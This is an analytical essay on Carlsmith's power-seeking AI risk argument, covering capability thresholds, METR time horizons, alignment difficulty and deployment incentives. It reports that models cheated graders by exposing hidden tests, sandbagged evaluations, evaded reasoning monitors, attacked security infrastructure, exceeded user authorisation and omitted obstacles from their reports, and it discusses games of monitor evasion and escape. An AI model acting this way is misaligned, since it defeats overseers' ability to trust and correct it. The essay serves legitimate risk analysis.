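If capability follows an exponential distribution, conditioning on its being above the threshold removes none of the variation. However high the threshold, the distance beyond it has the same distribution as the original distance from zero. AI progress could produce this pattern if capability grew steadily but there was the same small chance every year that progress would stop for good. Knowing that capability had passed the threshold would then not help us predict how much further it would go.

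In some distributions, the values above a cutoff vary more than the full set does. For example, statisticians often model very large fortunes with a Pareto distribution. If its variance is finite, keeping only the values above twice the minimum quadruples the variance.

Which distribution is right depends partly on the units. If the logarithm of the time horizon is exponentially distributed, the time horizon itself has a Pareto distribution. Both scales describe the same futures, with the same probabilities for the premises in each one, but the cut leaves the variance of the logarithm unchanged and increases the variance of the time horizon. The percentages only measure coupling on a scale where the probabilities rise roughly linearly, and nobody knows what that scale is.

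The straight lines also can't continue indefinitely, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Once AI systems are so capable that disempowerment is almost certain if they are misaligned, making them ten times as capable barely raises the probability. Much of the variation in a long upper tail may therefore have little effect on the calculation.

Carlsmith argues that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit, since a brain has to fit in a skull, runs on about 20 watts, and uses neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Computers have none of these constraints. This counts against a distribution of AI capabilities that ends just above the best humans, though we can't infer from it how far AI will get by 2070.

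Statisticians face a similar problem when they compare groups that differ in some background factor, or *confounder*. If the people taking a drug are older than those who are not, they can divide everyone into age classes and compare people only within each class. Some bias remains because ages still differ within a class. *The Central Role of the Propensity Score in Observational Studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1981) cites William Cochran's 1968 result that, for many continuous distributions, five classes are enough to remove at least 90% of the bias.

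They themselves used five classes to compare 1,515 heart patients, some of whom had bypass surgery while others took drugs. The confounder was each patient's estimated probability of having surgery, given 74 medical and demographic measurements. In the class with the highest probabilities, 234 of 303 patients had surgery, compared with 26 of 303 in the lowest. The surgical and drug groups initially differed considerably, but within the classes their measurements matched better than would be expected from random assignment. Large datasets may need more than five classes, according to *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences*.

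A capability threshold divides futures into just two classes, and premise 1 puts us in the upper one. For a normal distribution split into equal classes, the differences within classes account on average for 36% of the variance with two classes, 21% with three and 10% with five. (When two groups differ only slightly in a normally distributed confounder, these are also the shares of the bias that remain, in line with Cochran's result.)

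The top class retains more variance than the average. With five classes, it retains 22% of the original variance because it has no upper limit, while the middle class retains only 2%. This may not matter much when the classes are age groups, but in Carlsmith's argument the top class contains the futures with the most capable systems, where the risk is probably greatest.

### The years between the crossing and 2070

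Premise 1 requires only that APS systems become feasible by 2070. It is satisfied whether they become feasible in 2040, which leaves thirty years for capability to grow before the deadline, or in 2065, which leaves five. In 2021, Carlsmith noted that the median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus put the first publicly known AGI in 2038. AGI is usually a higher bar than APS, so the forecasters were implicitly allowing for several decades of growth before 2070.

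The date can link the later premises by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crossing is equally likely to happen in 2040 or 2065. Premise 4 has a probability of 80% after the early crossing and 40% after the late one. For premise 5, read as a failure to contain the damage once it has happened, the figures are 50% and 20%. The averages are 60% and 35%, so multiplying them gives 21%. The true joint probability is 24%, because a trillion dollars of damage makes the early crossing twice as likely as the late one and raises the probability of disempowerment from 35% to 40%. (An early crossing also gives people more time to learn from failures, which could make the link weaker than it is here.)

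How much capabilities can grow in the remaining years depends on how quickly time horizons double. METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months. When it released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024. Time horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year at the slower rate and about 17-fold at the faster one. Two years after a system that can do one-hour tasks, the slower rate would produce one that can do 11-hour tasks, and the faster rate one that can do 290-hour tasks, or about seven working weeks.

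Neither rate is a sound basis for forecasting to 2070. METR says it has seen no sign of the exponential trend slowing down, but that this isn't much help for long-range forecasts, because the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential. Small differences in the early data can imply very different levels at which the curve flattens out, and we would need to know that level to say how far capability will rise above the threshold.

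Even the current level is uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers nearly eight months of progress. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which include too few long ones.

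Cheating also makes capabilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how METR handled runs in which the model cheated. In some runs, Sol hid exploits in its interim submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

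*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's next set of evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage of the results. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse where success depends on judgment. For instance, the models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

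The growth rate can also change. METR spent August to October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The ratio was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that figure very uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

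If METR is right about the cause of the acceleration, capability differences between possible futures will tend to widen after the threshold is crossed. Stronger systems speed up research, which produces still stronger systems, so a future that starts slightly ahead pulls further ahead. This feedback may not continue, because researchers could run short of computing power or good ideas.

Well-informed observers disagree even about the next year or two. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts us less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI with little human help. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that such forecasts rest on tidy benchmark tasks. He reads OpenAI's data as showing that, from June to October 2026, the length of real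 internal tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

Both could be partly right, because METR's index for Anthropic and its time horizons mostly measure performance on tasks that are easy to check. But if the evidence allows such different views of 2027, a forecast for 2070 has to cover a very wide range of capability.

### Whether the systems of 2026 already qualify

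Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. It is no longer obvious that the best systems lack either. Superhuman hacking alone would satisfy his condition of advanced capability.

OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability in September 2026. This is evidence that the model is a formidable hacker, but a risk category is not a comparison with the best human hackers. METR measures task lengths using skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, so a system with a long time horizon could still fall short of the world's best. Isolated feats would not be enough either, because the system has to automate the task more or less fully.

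GDPx includes cybersecurity, but its results there are a poor guide to capability because safety filters limited some of the strongest models. Premise 1 concerns what it is possible to build, so refusals don't count against it. A system that outperforms every human hacker is feasible if a developer can build it, even if the developer then trains it to decline most requests.

Agentic planning is the easiest of the three properties to attribute to current models. METR's evaluations put models in a software environment where they take many steps towards a goal, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scheme for uncovering the hidden tests is hard to describe without calling it a plan. Strategic awareness is less clear. A current chatbot can sensibly explain what would happen if it resisted being switched off, but Carlsmith requires a system to use such knowledge when it makes plans. A model that exploits its grading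 software has understood something about its situation, but that takes much less understanding than representing the effects of gaining power over people.

A related dispute is whether Astra counts as AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman suggested that people may look back on Astra as the first AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that helps it manage its context. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, replied that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

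Neither side's case settles whether Astra is an APS system. Being good at these puzzles, like being good at Go, confers almost no power. But Carlsmith set his threshold below AGI, so someone who agrees with the ARC Prize Foundation can still think that Astra is above it. The best systems of 2026 seem to be near the threshold and may be over it. If they are over it, hacking is the skill most likely to have put them there.

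If today's systems are already above the threshold, premise 1 is true, so conditioning on it rules out no futures. All the variation in capability between now and 2070 remains, whatever the shape of the distribution. The threshold then removes none of the error from multiplying averages, whereas it removes about half in the three-band example.

It would then be too simple to replace Carlsmith's 65% with 100% and leave his other figures alone. Premise 1 would be true even if AI never got much better than it is now, and the low risk in that future should lower the probabilities of the later premises given only that the threshold is crossed. A crossing in 2026 also leaves 44 years for capability to grow, which could raise those probabilities. Learning whether AI will cross a higher threshold would still be informative. The more precise threshold Carlsmith prefers is that unaided machines can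 do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, and it is easy to imagine futures in which AI never gets that far.

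## Capability and the misalignment premise

Premise 3 is that practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look good enough to deploy. It could be false even if alignment took decades of work, as long as misaligned systems misbehaved so openly that nobody wanted to deploy them.

Capability can affect the premise by changing how hard alignment is, or by changing how good the misaligned systems look. (Whether anyone goes on to deploy them is a matter for premise 4.)

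Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 needs no correction for coupling, since the premise comes before deployment and disempowerment in the chain. But how much granting premise 3 should change one's view of the systems' capability depends on how the premise's probability varies with capability. The table below reuses the three capability bands and their invented numbers. In every row, premise 3 still averages 40% and premises 4 and 5 keep their earlier probabilities, so multiplying the averages gives 10.4%.

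| Premise 3 as capability grows | Low band | Middle band | High band | Weight of high band after granting premise 3 | Premises 3–5 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 16.5% |
| Equally likely | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 12.1% |
| Less likely | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 7.6% |

If misalignment becomes less likely as capability grows, multiplying the averages gives too high an answer. If it is equally likely at every level, the answer is still too low, but only by 1.7 percentage points instead of 6.1. (The remaining error arises because deployment and disempowerment still become likely together.)

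### Why alignment could get harder

More capability can make a system seek power even if its objectives stay the same. Carlsmith points out that most people would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque but don't try to start a billion-dollar company, because they would probably fail. Similarly, an AI system that would benefit from more computing power has no reason to break into a data centre if it is bound to fail and get caught. With better hacking skills, the same system might try. Weak systems also have more reason to cooperate with humans and make do with the resources humans give them.

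Stronger optimisation can also expose flaws in the training objectives. Developers usually train a system on a *proxy*, something that correlates with the behaviour they want but isn't identical to it. In one experiment Carlsmith describes, people rated a simulated hand on how well it grasped an object, and it learned to move so that it only appeared to grasp it. Such faults are generally easy to fix in weak systems. But people want advanced AI partly because it finds solutions they wouldn't think of, and the more such solutions a system can find, the harder it is to foresee which will satisfy the proxy without doing what the developers wanted.

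Some older experimental evidence supports this. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) cites 2022 work by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal when the training goal was misspecified. Sometimes the divergence appeared very suddenly. If something similar happened above the APS threshold, the probability of premise 3 might hardly change over a wide range of capability and then jump. However, an agent can stray from the intended goal without seeking power, and Carlsmith leaves open which kinds of power-seeking, if any, a flawed proxy would produce.

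Even if the training goal is perfect, a system may learn a different one. Suppose developers train a system to find the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system may learn to look for green arrows. It isn't clear how capability affects this problem. A sophisticated system with almost any long-term objective has a reason to behave well in training, since that may lead to deployment and more influence. Good behaviour therefore becomes weaker evidence of good objectives. But Carlsmith allows that once systems can understand what their trainers are looking for, the best performers may be those that pursue it for its own sake.

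People also find it harder to judge the work of a system that surpasses them. The system may consider options that no human would, or rely on facts about physics or social life that humans haven't discovered. Human raters then reward whatever looks good to them. Carlsmith doubts that learning to read a system's internal workings would fully solve this, because people may struggle to predict an agent much more sophisticated than they are, even if they understand its parts well.

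Testing is less informative if a misaligned system can tell what the testers want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the systems a company trains are misaligned, that aligned systems always pass its safety tests, and that misaligned ones pass 10% of the time. A system that passes then has a 9% chance of being misaligned. If misaligned systems can fool the tests 90% of the time, that chance rises to 47%, and the company learns almost nothing from a pass. Deception affects both sides of the comparison in premise 3. Developers can't correct faults they don't see, which makes alignment harder, and a misaligned system that passes every test looks as attractive as an aligned one.

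Even very simple systems can defeat a test. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he measured each mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and pause their replication there. When he made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them passed. An APS system has the planning ability and strategic awareness that these organisms lacked, so it could look for such a loophole deliberately.

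A safety method that works at one level of capability may stop working at a higher one. Carlsmith compares the problem to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. His employer can keep him away from the company's bank account and rely on the law to deter theft, but both precautions would be less reliable if Bob were better at hacking or avoiding detection. Giving AI systems only short-term objectives also becomes less reliable as capability grows, because a very capable system can do a lot of harm in a short time. Competition makes the problem worse, since developers have strong incentives to keep increasing capability whether or not their safety methods keep up.

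The danger depends on which capabilities increase. Carlsmith thinks a system that excels at one kind of scientific research but is poor at hacking and persuasion would be much less dangerous than a generalist, but about as useful for curing cancer. Progress confined to such specialists might barely affect premise 3. But he also sees reasons for developers to prefer general systems, which adapt better to new tasks and may be cheaper to create than many separate specialists.

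### Why it could get easier

Some classic worries about AI involve machines that take instructions too literally. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours to test treatments. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presented this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rejected it because it would cause unnecessary harm. He argues that systems with this much moral understanding are less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. He also expects misalignment from misapplied training to become less common as systems become more capable and encounter more varied situations.

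Carlsmith agrees that AI systems will probably come to understand what people want, but he distinguishes understanding an objective from pursuing it. In his example, developers train sophisticated agents to get bananas in a complex environment that requires understanding humans. The agents might learn exactly what humans mean by "aligned behaviour", and behave that way whenever humans reward them with bananas, while still caring only about bananas. We can't tell from GPT-4o's answer which kind of system it is, because a system that cared about human welfare and one that only knew what people wanted to hear would both reject the tumour plan. The answer is good evidence against literal-mindedness, but the same understanding could make a system with bad objectives more convincing.

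AI could also help with alignment itself. Developers might align some fairly advanced systems and use them to find methods that work on stronger ones. Carlsmith thinks this may be necessary, since alignment research will have to keep pace with increasingly automated AI development. But these systems might not find an adequate plan either. Developers would then need more capable systems to keep looking, and might reach the limit of what they know how to align before finding one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes the same uncertainty in terms of an "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. The paper explains that automation could widen or narrow this gap, and that a company able to provide more oversight may still decide against it because of the cost.

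The philosopher David Wallace, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, suspects that understanding an AI system's goals is closely connected to knowing how to build APS systems. He doubts that developers will instil goals by anything as crude as training data. If he is right, the knowledge needed to reach the threshold would also make alignment easier, and premise 3 would be less likely even at the threshold. Its probability would keep falling above the threshold only if each further advance required a better understanding of goals.

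Progress since Wallace's review counts against his suggestion. Developers have brought AI systems close to the APS threshold, and perhaps over it, largely by training them on data. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in its evaluation, which suggests that OpenAI did not have full control of the model's objectives. Carlsmith expected this when he wrote that developers can train bigger models without being able to interpret them. Wallace could still be right about much stronger systems, if training alone turns out not to be enough to produce them.

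### Comparisons between stronger and weaker systems

Three recent studies compare AI systems at different levels of capability, though none of them measures premise 3 directly.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tests how well weaker systems can oversee stronger ones by having language models play four games, each between an overseer and an adversary. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for malicious changes to a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop an AI from escaping its developer. The researchers rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point advantage means ten-to-one odds of winning. They then fitted lines relating each model's skill at a game to its general capability, measured by its rating on the Chatbot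 Arena website.

From these lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system were 400 points above the first overseer in general capability. They allowed for intermediate models, with each one overseeing the next after being overseen itself. The success rate was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Even the Debate rate is poor, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

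These figures concern the gap between two systems, whereas premise 3 depends on what happens as capability rises. For a single round of oversight, let the overseer have general capability $g_O$ and the adversary $g_A$. If skill at the game rises in a straight line for each, the overseer's advantage in Elo points is

$$(a_O + m_O\, g_O) - (a_A + m_A\, g_A)$$

where the $a$'s are the starting points of the two lines and the $m$'s are their slopes. If only the adversary improves, the overseer loses $m_A$ points of advantage for every point of general capability the adversary gains. If both improve equally, the advantage changes by $m_O - m_A$ per point, so oversight gets *easier* if the overseer's line is steeper.

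Overseers gained more from added capability than their adversaries did in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, while adversaries gained more in Backdoor Code. There, the stronger models were mainly better at writing backdoors that worked, and no better at hiding them. Premise 3 may therefore depend less on how capable AI is than on whether its overseers keep up. People don't improve as fast as AI does, so relying on unaided humans would tend to make misalignment more likely as capability rises, but relying on AI overseers only slightly weaker than the systems they check might not. However, the games are simple, and the adversaries were deceptive only because the researchers instructed them to be. A system hiding its own objectives might behave differently.

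Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being erratic. They gave models the same questions at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model's error can be divided into bias, the consistent part, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, variance's share of the error stayed constant or grew with model size, although this trend was noisy. Errors by Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini also became more erratic the longer the models reasoned.

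A system that fails erratically is less likely to carry out a long plan to gain power, so these results could mean that premise 3 becomes less likely as systems take on harder tasks. But tasks that are hard for today's models will be easy for stronger ones, and errors on easy tasks became more consistent. The measure also gives only the share of error that comes from variance. If a model's total error falls from 40 to 10 while that share rises from 50% to 70%, its consistent error falls from 20 to 3. A small amount of consistent error could still be very dangerous if it took the form of power-seeking.

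The tasks also had clear correct answers, so they hardly tested what happens when developers specify the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues worry that in such cases the wrong goal would become the main source of error, because the other sources disappear as models improve. Stronger models would then pursue the wrong goal more reliably, as Carlsmith's argument about proxies predicts.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can help with alignment. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and power-seeking, in open models with two to seven billion parameters. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. 28 human researchers also had up to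 eight hours each to propose a method, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven problems they worked on. However, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per problem.

Another experiment comes closer to the situation in premise 3, because the weaker model did the alignment. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores 158 on a capability index where Sonnet 5 scores 156. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% in automated alignment audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is promising for small steps in capability, but the gap was only two points, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

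Chen and colleagues' methods also require a test for the failure. The most capable systems may have new or rare failures that no benchmark covers, or failures that appear only after days of independent work. Chen and colleagues expect that such problems could make alignment progress more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure. They also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and warn that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the results.

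Together, the three studies make it hard to defend a steep rise in the probability of premise 3, such as the rise from 25% to 70% in the three-band example. A gentle rise still seems more plausible than a fall, because the encouraging results mostly concern failures that people can already measure, and failures will be hardest to measure in systems far above the threshold.

### Whether misaligned systems would seek power at all

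All this assumes that a system with problematic objectives will usually seek power. Carlsmith calls this *instrumental convergence* and lists it among the parts of his argument most likely to mislead. Training might teach a system not to consider plans that involve grabbing power, even if some of its objectives are wrong. He thinks such a system is possible but hard to make, because it would have to keep ignoring useful plans it could recognise.

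Thorstad also reviewed Carlsmith's report, asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1%. In his 2026 paper he distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in this way only if many systems wanted power so much that they were willing to disempower humanity, and he finds that the leading arguments don't establish that they would.

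That is a good objection to jumping from "power is useful" to catastrophe, but premise 3 doesn't require such an extreme desire for power. A system that stole some computing time because of a flaw in its objectives would count as PS-misaligned. Thorstad's argument therefore applies at least as much to the later premises, and it doesn't come close to showing that premise 3 is almost certainly false.

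Capability also matters to one of the conditions that Thorstad thinks could make a system dangerous enough, which he calls "rapid swamping". Suppose a system assigns a cost $D$ to disempowering humanity and a value $v$ to each unit of some other goal. If disempowering humanity would let it achieve $A$ more units of that goal, the benefit outweighs the cost when

$$v \times A > D$$

More capable systems can usually do more with power, so $A$ can rise with capability while $v$ and $D$ stay the same. A system could then become dangerous without any change in its values. This wouldn't happen if it treated disempowering humanity as unacceptable no matter how much it could gain, or if getting more of what it wants soon became worth little to it.

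Someone who thinks premise 3 is very improbable at every capability level can still make a proportionally large error by multiplying averages. Suppose the premise's probability averages 0.1% but rises across the three bands in the same proportions as in the original example. The joint probability of premises 3 to 5 is then 0.041%, while the product of the averages is 0.026%. The difference hardly matters in absolute terms, but the joint probability is still about 1.6 times the product, as it was when premise 3 averaged 40%.

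Doubt about instrumental convergence also links premises 3 and 4, independently of capability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that instrumental convergence is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, premise 3 has a probability of 70% and premise 4 has a probability of 80%. If it is false, the probabilities are 10% and 20%. The premises' average probabilities are then 40% and 50%, which multiply to 20%, but the probability that both hold is 29%.

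## Capability and the deployment premise

Three things have to happen for premise 4 to be true. Someone deploys an APS system that is PS-misaligned, the system meets inputs on which it seeks power, and the damage from all such systems together exceeds $1 trillion. Call these steps $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$. Given premises 1 to 3, the probability of premise 4 at capability level $c$ is

$$p_4(c) = P(S_1 \mid c) \times P(S_2 \mid S_1, c) \times P(S_3 \mid S_1, S_2, c)$$

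More capability could raise one of these factors and lower another, so whether premise 4 becomes more or less likely depends on which effect is larger.

Carlsmith counts a system as deployed once it leaves development and testing and gains real-world influence, even if it only gives advice that people follow. The second step then follows by definition if the system is *practically* PS-misaligned, and is uncertain only for systems that are PS-misaligned in the wider sense.

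### How capability could make the premise more likely

Carlsmith doesn't expect people to deploy obviously misaligned systems on purpose. For example, nobody would buy a house-cleaning robot that kept killing cats. He worries more about systems that do well in every test, because they are useful enough to be hard to turn down.

He illustrates this with a story in which scientists engineer chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, confine them to a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, cure cancer and devise winning military strategies. They don't care about helping humans, though, and would seize power if that brought them more food. In the next pandemic, people would face strong pressure to let them design a vaccine. Politicians would want their help in elections and companies in business, and anyone who refused it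 would lose to rivals who used it. Even if the chimpanzees cooperated at first, people would use them in more and more ways and eventually give them a chance to take power.

Cleverer chimpanzees attract more users, which makes the first step more likely, and each new use is another chance for the second step to happen. The story leaves out laws and liability, which might stop people from hiring the chimpanzees, but Carlsmith considers such limits elsewhere. Developers who race each other may cut back on safety, which pressures their rivals to do the same. But he points out that pharmaceutical companies also compete fiercely without abandoning safety, possibly because regulation and liability prevent it.

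Competition could also give the least careful developers the strongest systems, because a developer that spends less on alignment can spend more on capability. Premise 4 would then become more likely as capability rises, even if each developer took equal care with all its systems. The effect could be weak, because Carlsmith expects responsible developers to have some advantages in talent and resources.

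A misaligned system may also try to get itself deployed. Carlsmith notes that it could deceive its safety testers, and could also appeal to people's ethical concerns about how they treat it, whether or not those concerns are justified. Developers will probably see clumsy attempts at deception first. He compares these to the lies of children, which adults can easily spot, but it is harder to spot the lies of someone much cleverer than oneself.

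Recent models provide some evidence on concealment. OpenAI monitors the written reasoning its models produce before acting. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has more control over this reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. Transformer, an online publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's admission that it probably could not catch the model doing this covertly. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, evades monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests and shows more signs of knowing when it is in a test.

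These results concern what the models *can* hide. OpenAI obtained most of the evidence on Astra by instructing it to evade monitors, and the company's other tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one set of tests, run without production safeguards, in which Sol tried 56% of the time to compromise the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task, while Astra never did. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations.

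Behaviour in tests is also an uncertain guide to the second step. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that a model can pass a safety evaluation and then behave differently in a real task. Users, tools and instructions vary too much for developers to test every combination. Models can also behave better in real use than in tests. OpenAI found that models more inclined to "metagame", roughly to reason about the assessment itself, obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests.

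The third step probably gives the clearest reason to expect a rise. Carlsmith's doubt about premise 4 based on limited capabilities applies mainly to this step. He also expects people to have strong incentives to avoid such costly mistakes. For comparison with the trillion dollars, he cites estimates of about $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster and about $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. Weak systems that cause $1 billion of damage per incident would need a thousand incidents to reach $1 trillion, while systems that cause $100 billion per incident would need ten.

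At very high levels of capability this could change. Carlsmith expects that, other things being equal, misaligned systems that are better at predicting consequences will make fewer mistakes that get them caught. A very capable system might therefore do no visible damage for years while it waited for a good opportunity. If no opportunity came by 2070, premise 4 would be false. A system could also take control of companies or governments without destroying much. This might still satisfy the premise, because Carlsmith gives a trillion dollars of damage only as an example of "high-impact" power-seeking.

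### Why developers might hold back stronger systems

Carlsmith begins his discussion of deployment with a comparison to aircraft, which most people would stop flying in if they crashed all the time. He adds that caution becomes more likely as the stakes rise. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes cost the company about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

A simple model shows when a developer should be more careful with a stronger system. Suppose the developer gains $B$ if the system behaves well, loses $L$ if it seeks power, and believes that it is misaligned with probability $q$. Deployment pays on average if $(1-q)B > qL$, which means

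$$q < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

The highest acceptable risk stays the same if gains and losses grow in proportion, and falls if losses grow faster. For example, with a possible gain of $10 billion and a possible loss of $90 billion, any risk below 10% is acceptable. For a stronger system that is twice as profitable but could do ten times as much harm, the limit is 2.2%.

These limits assume that the developer bears the whole loss. If it bears only a tenth and other people bear the rest, it will accept risks of up to 53% for the weaker system and 18% for the stronger one. The limit for the stronger system is still lower, but it rises about eightfold, compared with fivefold for the weaker one. Carlsmith sees a similar problem in climate change, where polluters don't bear all the harm their emissions cause.

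Several AI companies have adopted safety frameworks that require stricter precautions as capability rises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before safeguards are ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a risk area. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it.

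GPT-6 Astra was the first test of the stricter rule. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said that only a small group of testers would initially have access to the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI also described Astra as its most aligned model to date, so these restrictions were a response to its capability.

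Despite the restrictions, OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and promised access to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers within days, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. The limits on cyber functions also mainly address misuse by people, whereas premise 4 concerns systems that seek power themselves. A model that refuses to help users hack is still capable of hacking. OpenAI treats misaligned action as a separate danger and monitors Astra for it whenever outside users run the model with tools.

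Alignment tests, by contrast, led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had also become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make a model persistent while keeping it within its limits.

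Developers could have made the same choice about a weak model that failed the same tests, so this decision doesn't show that they are stricter with stronger systems. Stronger models might still fail more often if they are more persistent, overstep their limits more often, and testers notice. But if they also become better at hiding what they do, they might pass more often.

Someone estimating these probabilities could also count such decisions twice. Premise 3 already requires that misaligned systems look attractive to deploy. If testing usually exposes the misalignment and developers then refuse to release the systems, that is a reason to lower the probability of premise 3. Someone who has already done so shouldn't lower the probability of premise 4 for the same reason.

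OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI was competing fiercely with Anthropic for business customers. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also the first model rated High for AI self-improvement that OpenAI had released to the public.

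Both decisions in 2026 delayed deployment by weeks. Premise 4 covers the period up to 2070, so a delay that short can make the premise false only if developers use the time to fix the problem. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in both cases, but its decisions are much better evidence that a developer will slow down than that the most capable systems will stay out of use.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under such a policy, competition can lead a company to keep developing a very capable system despite inadequate safeguards.

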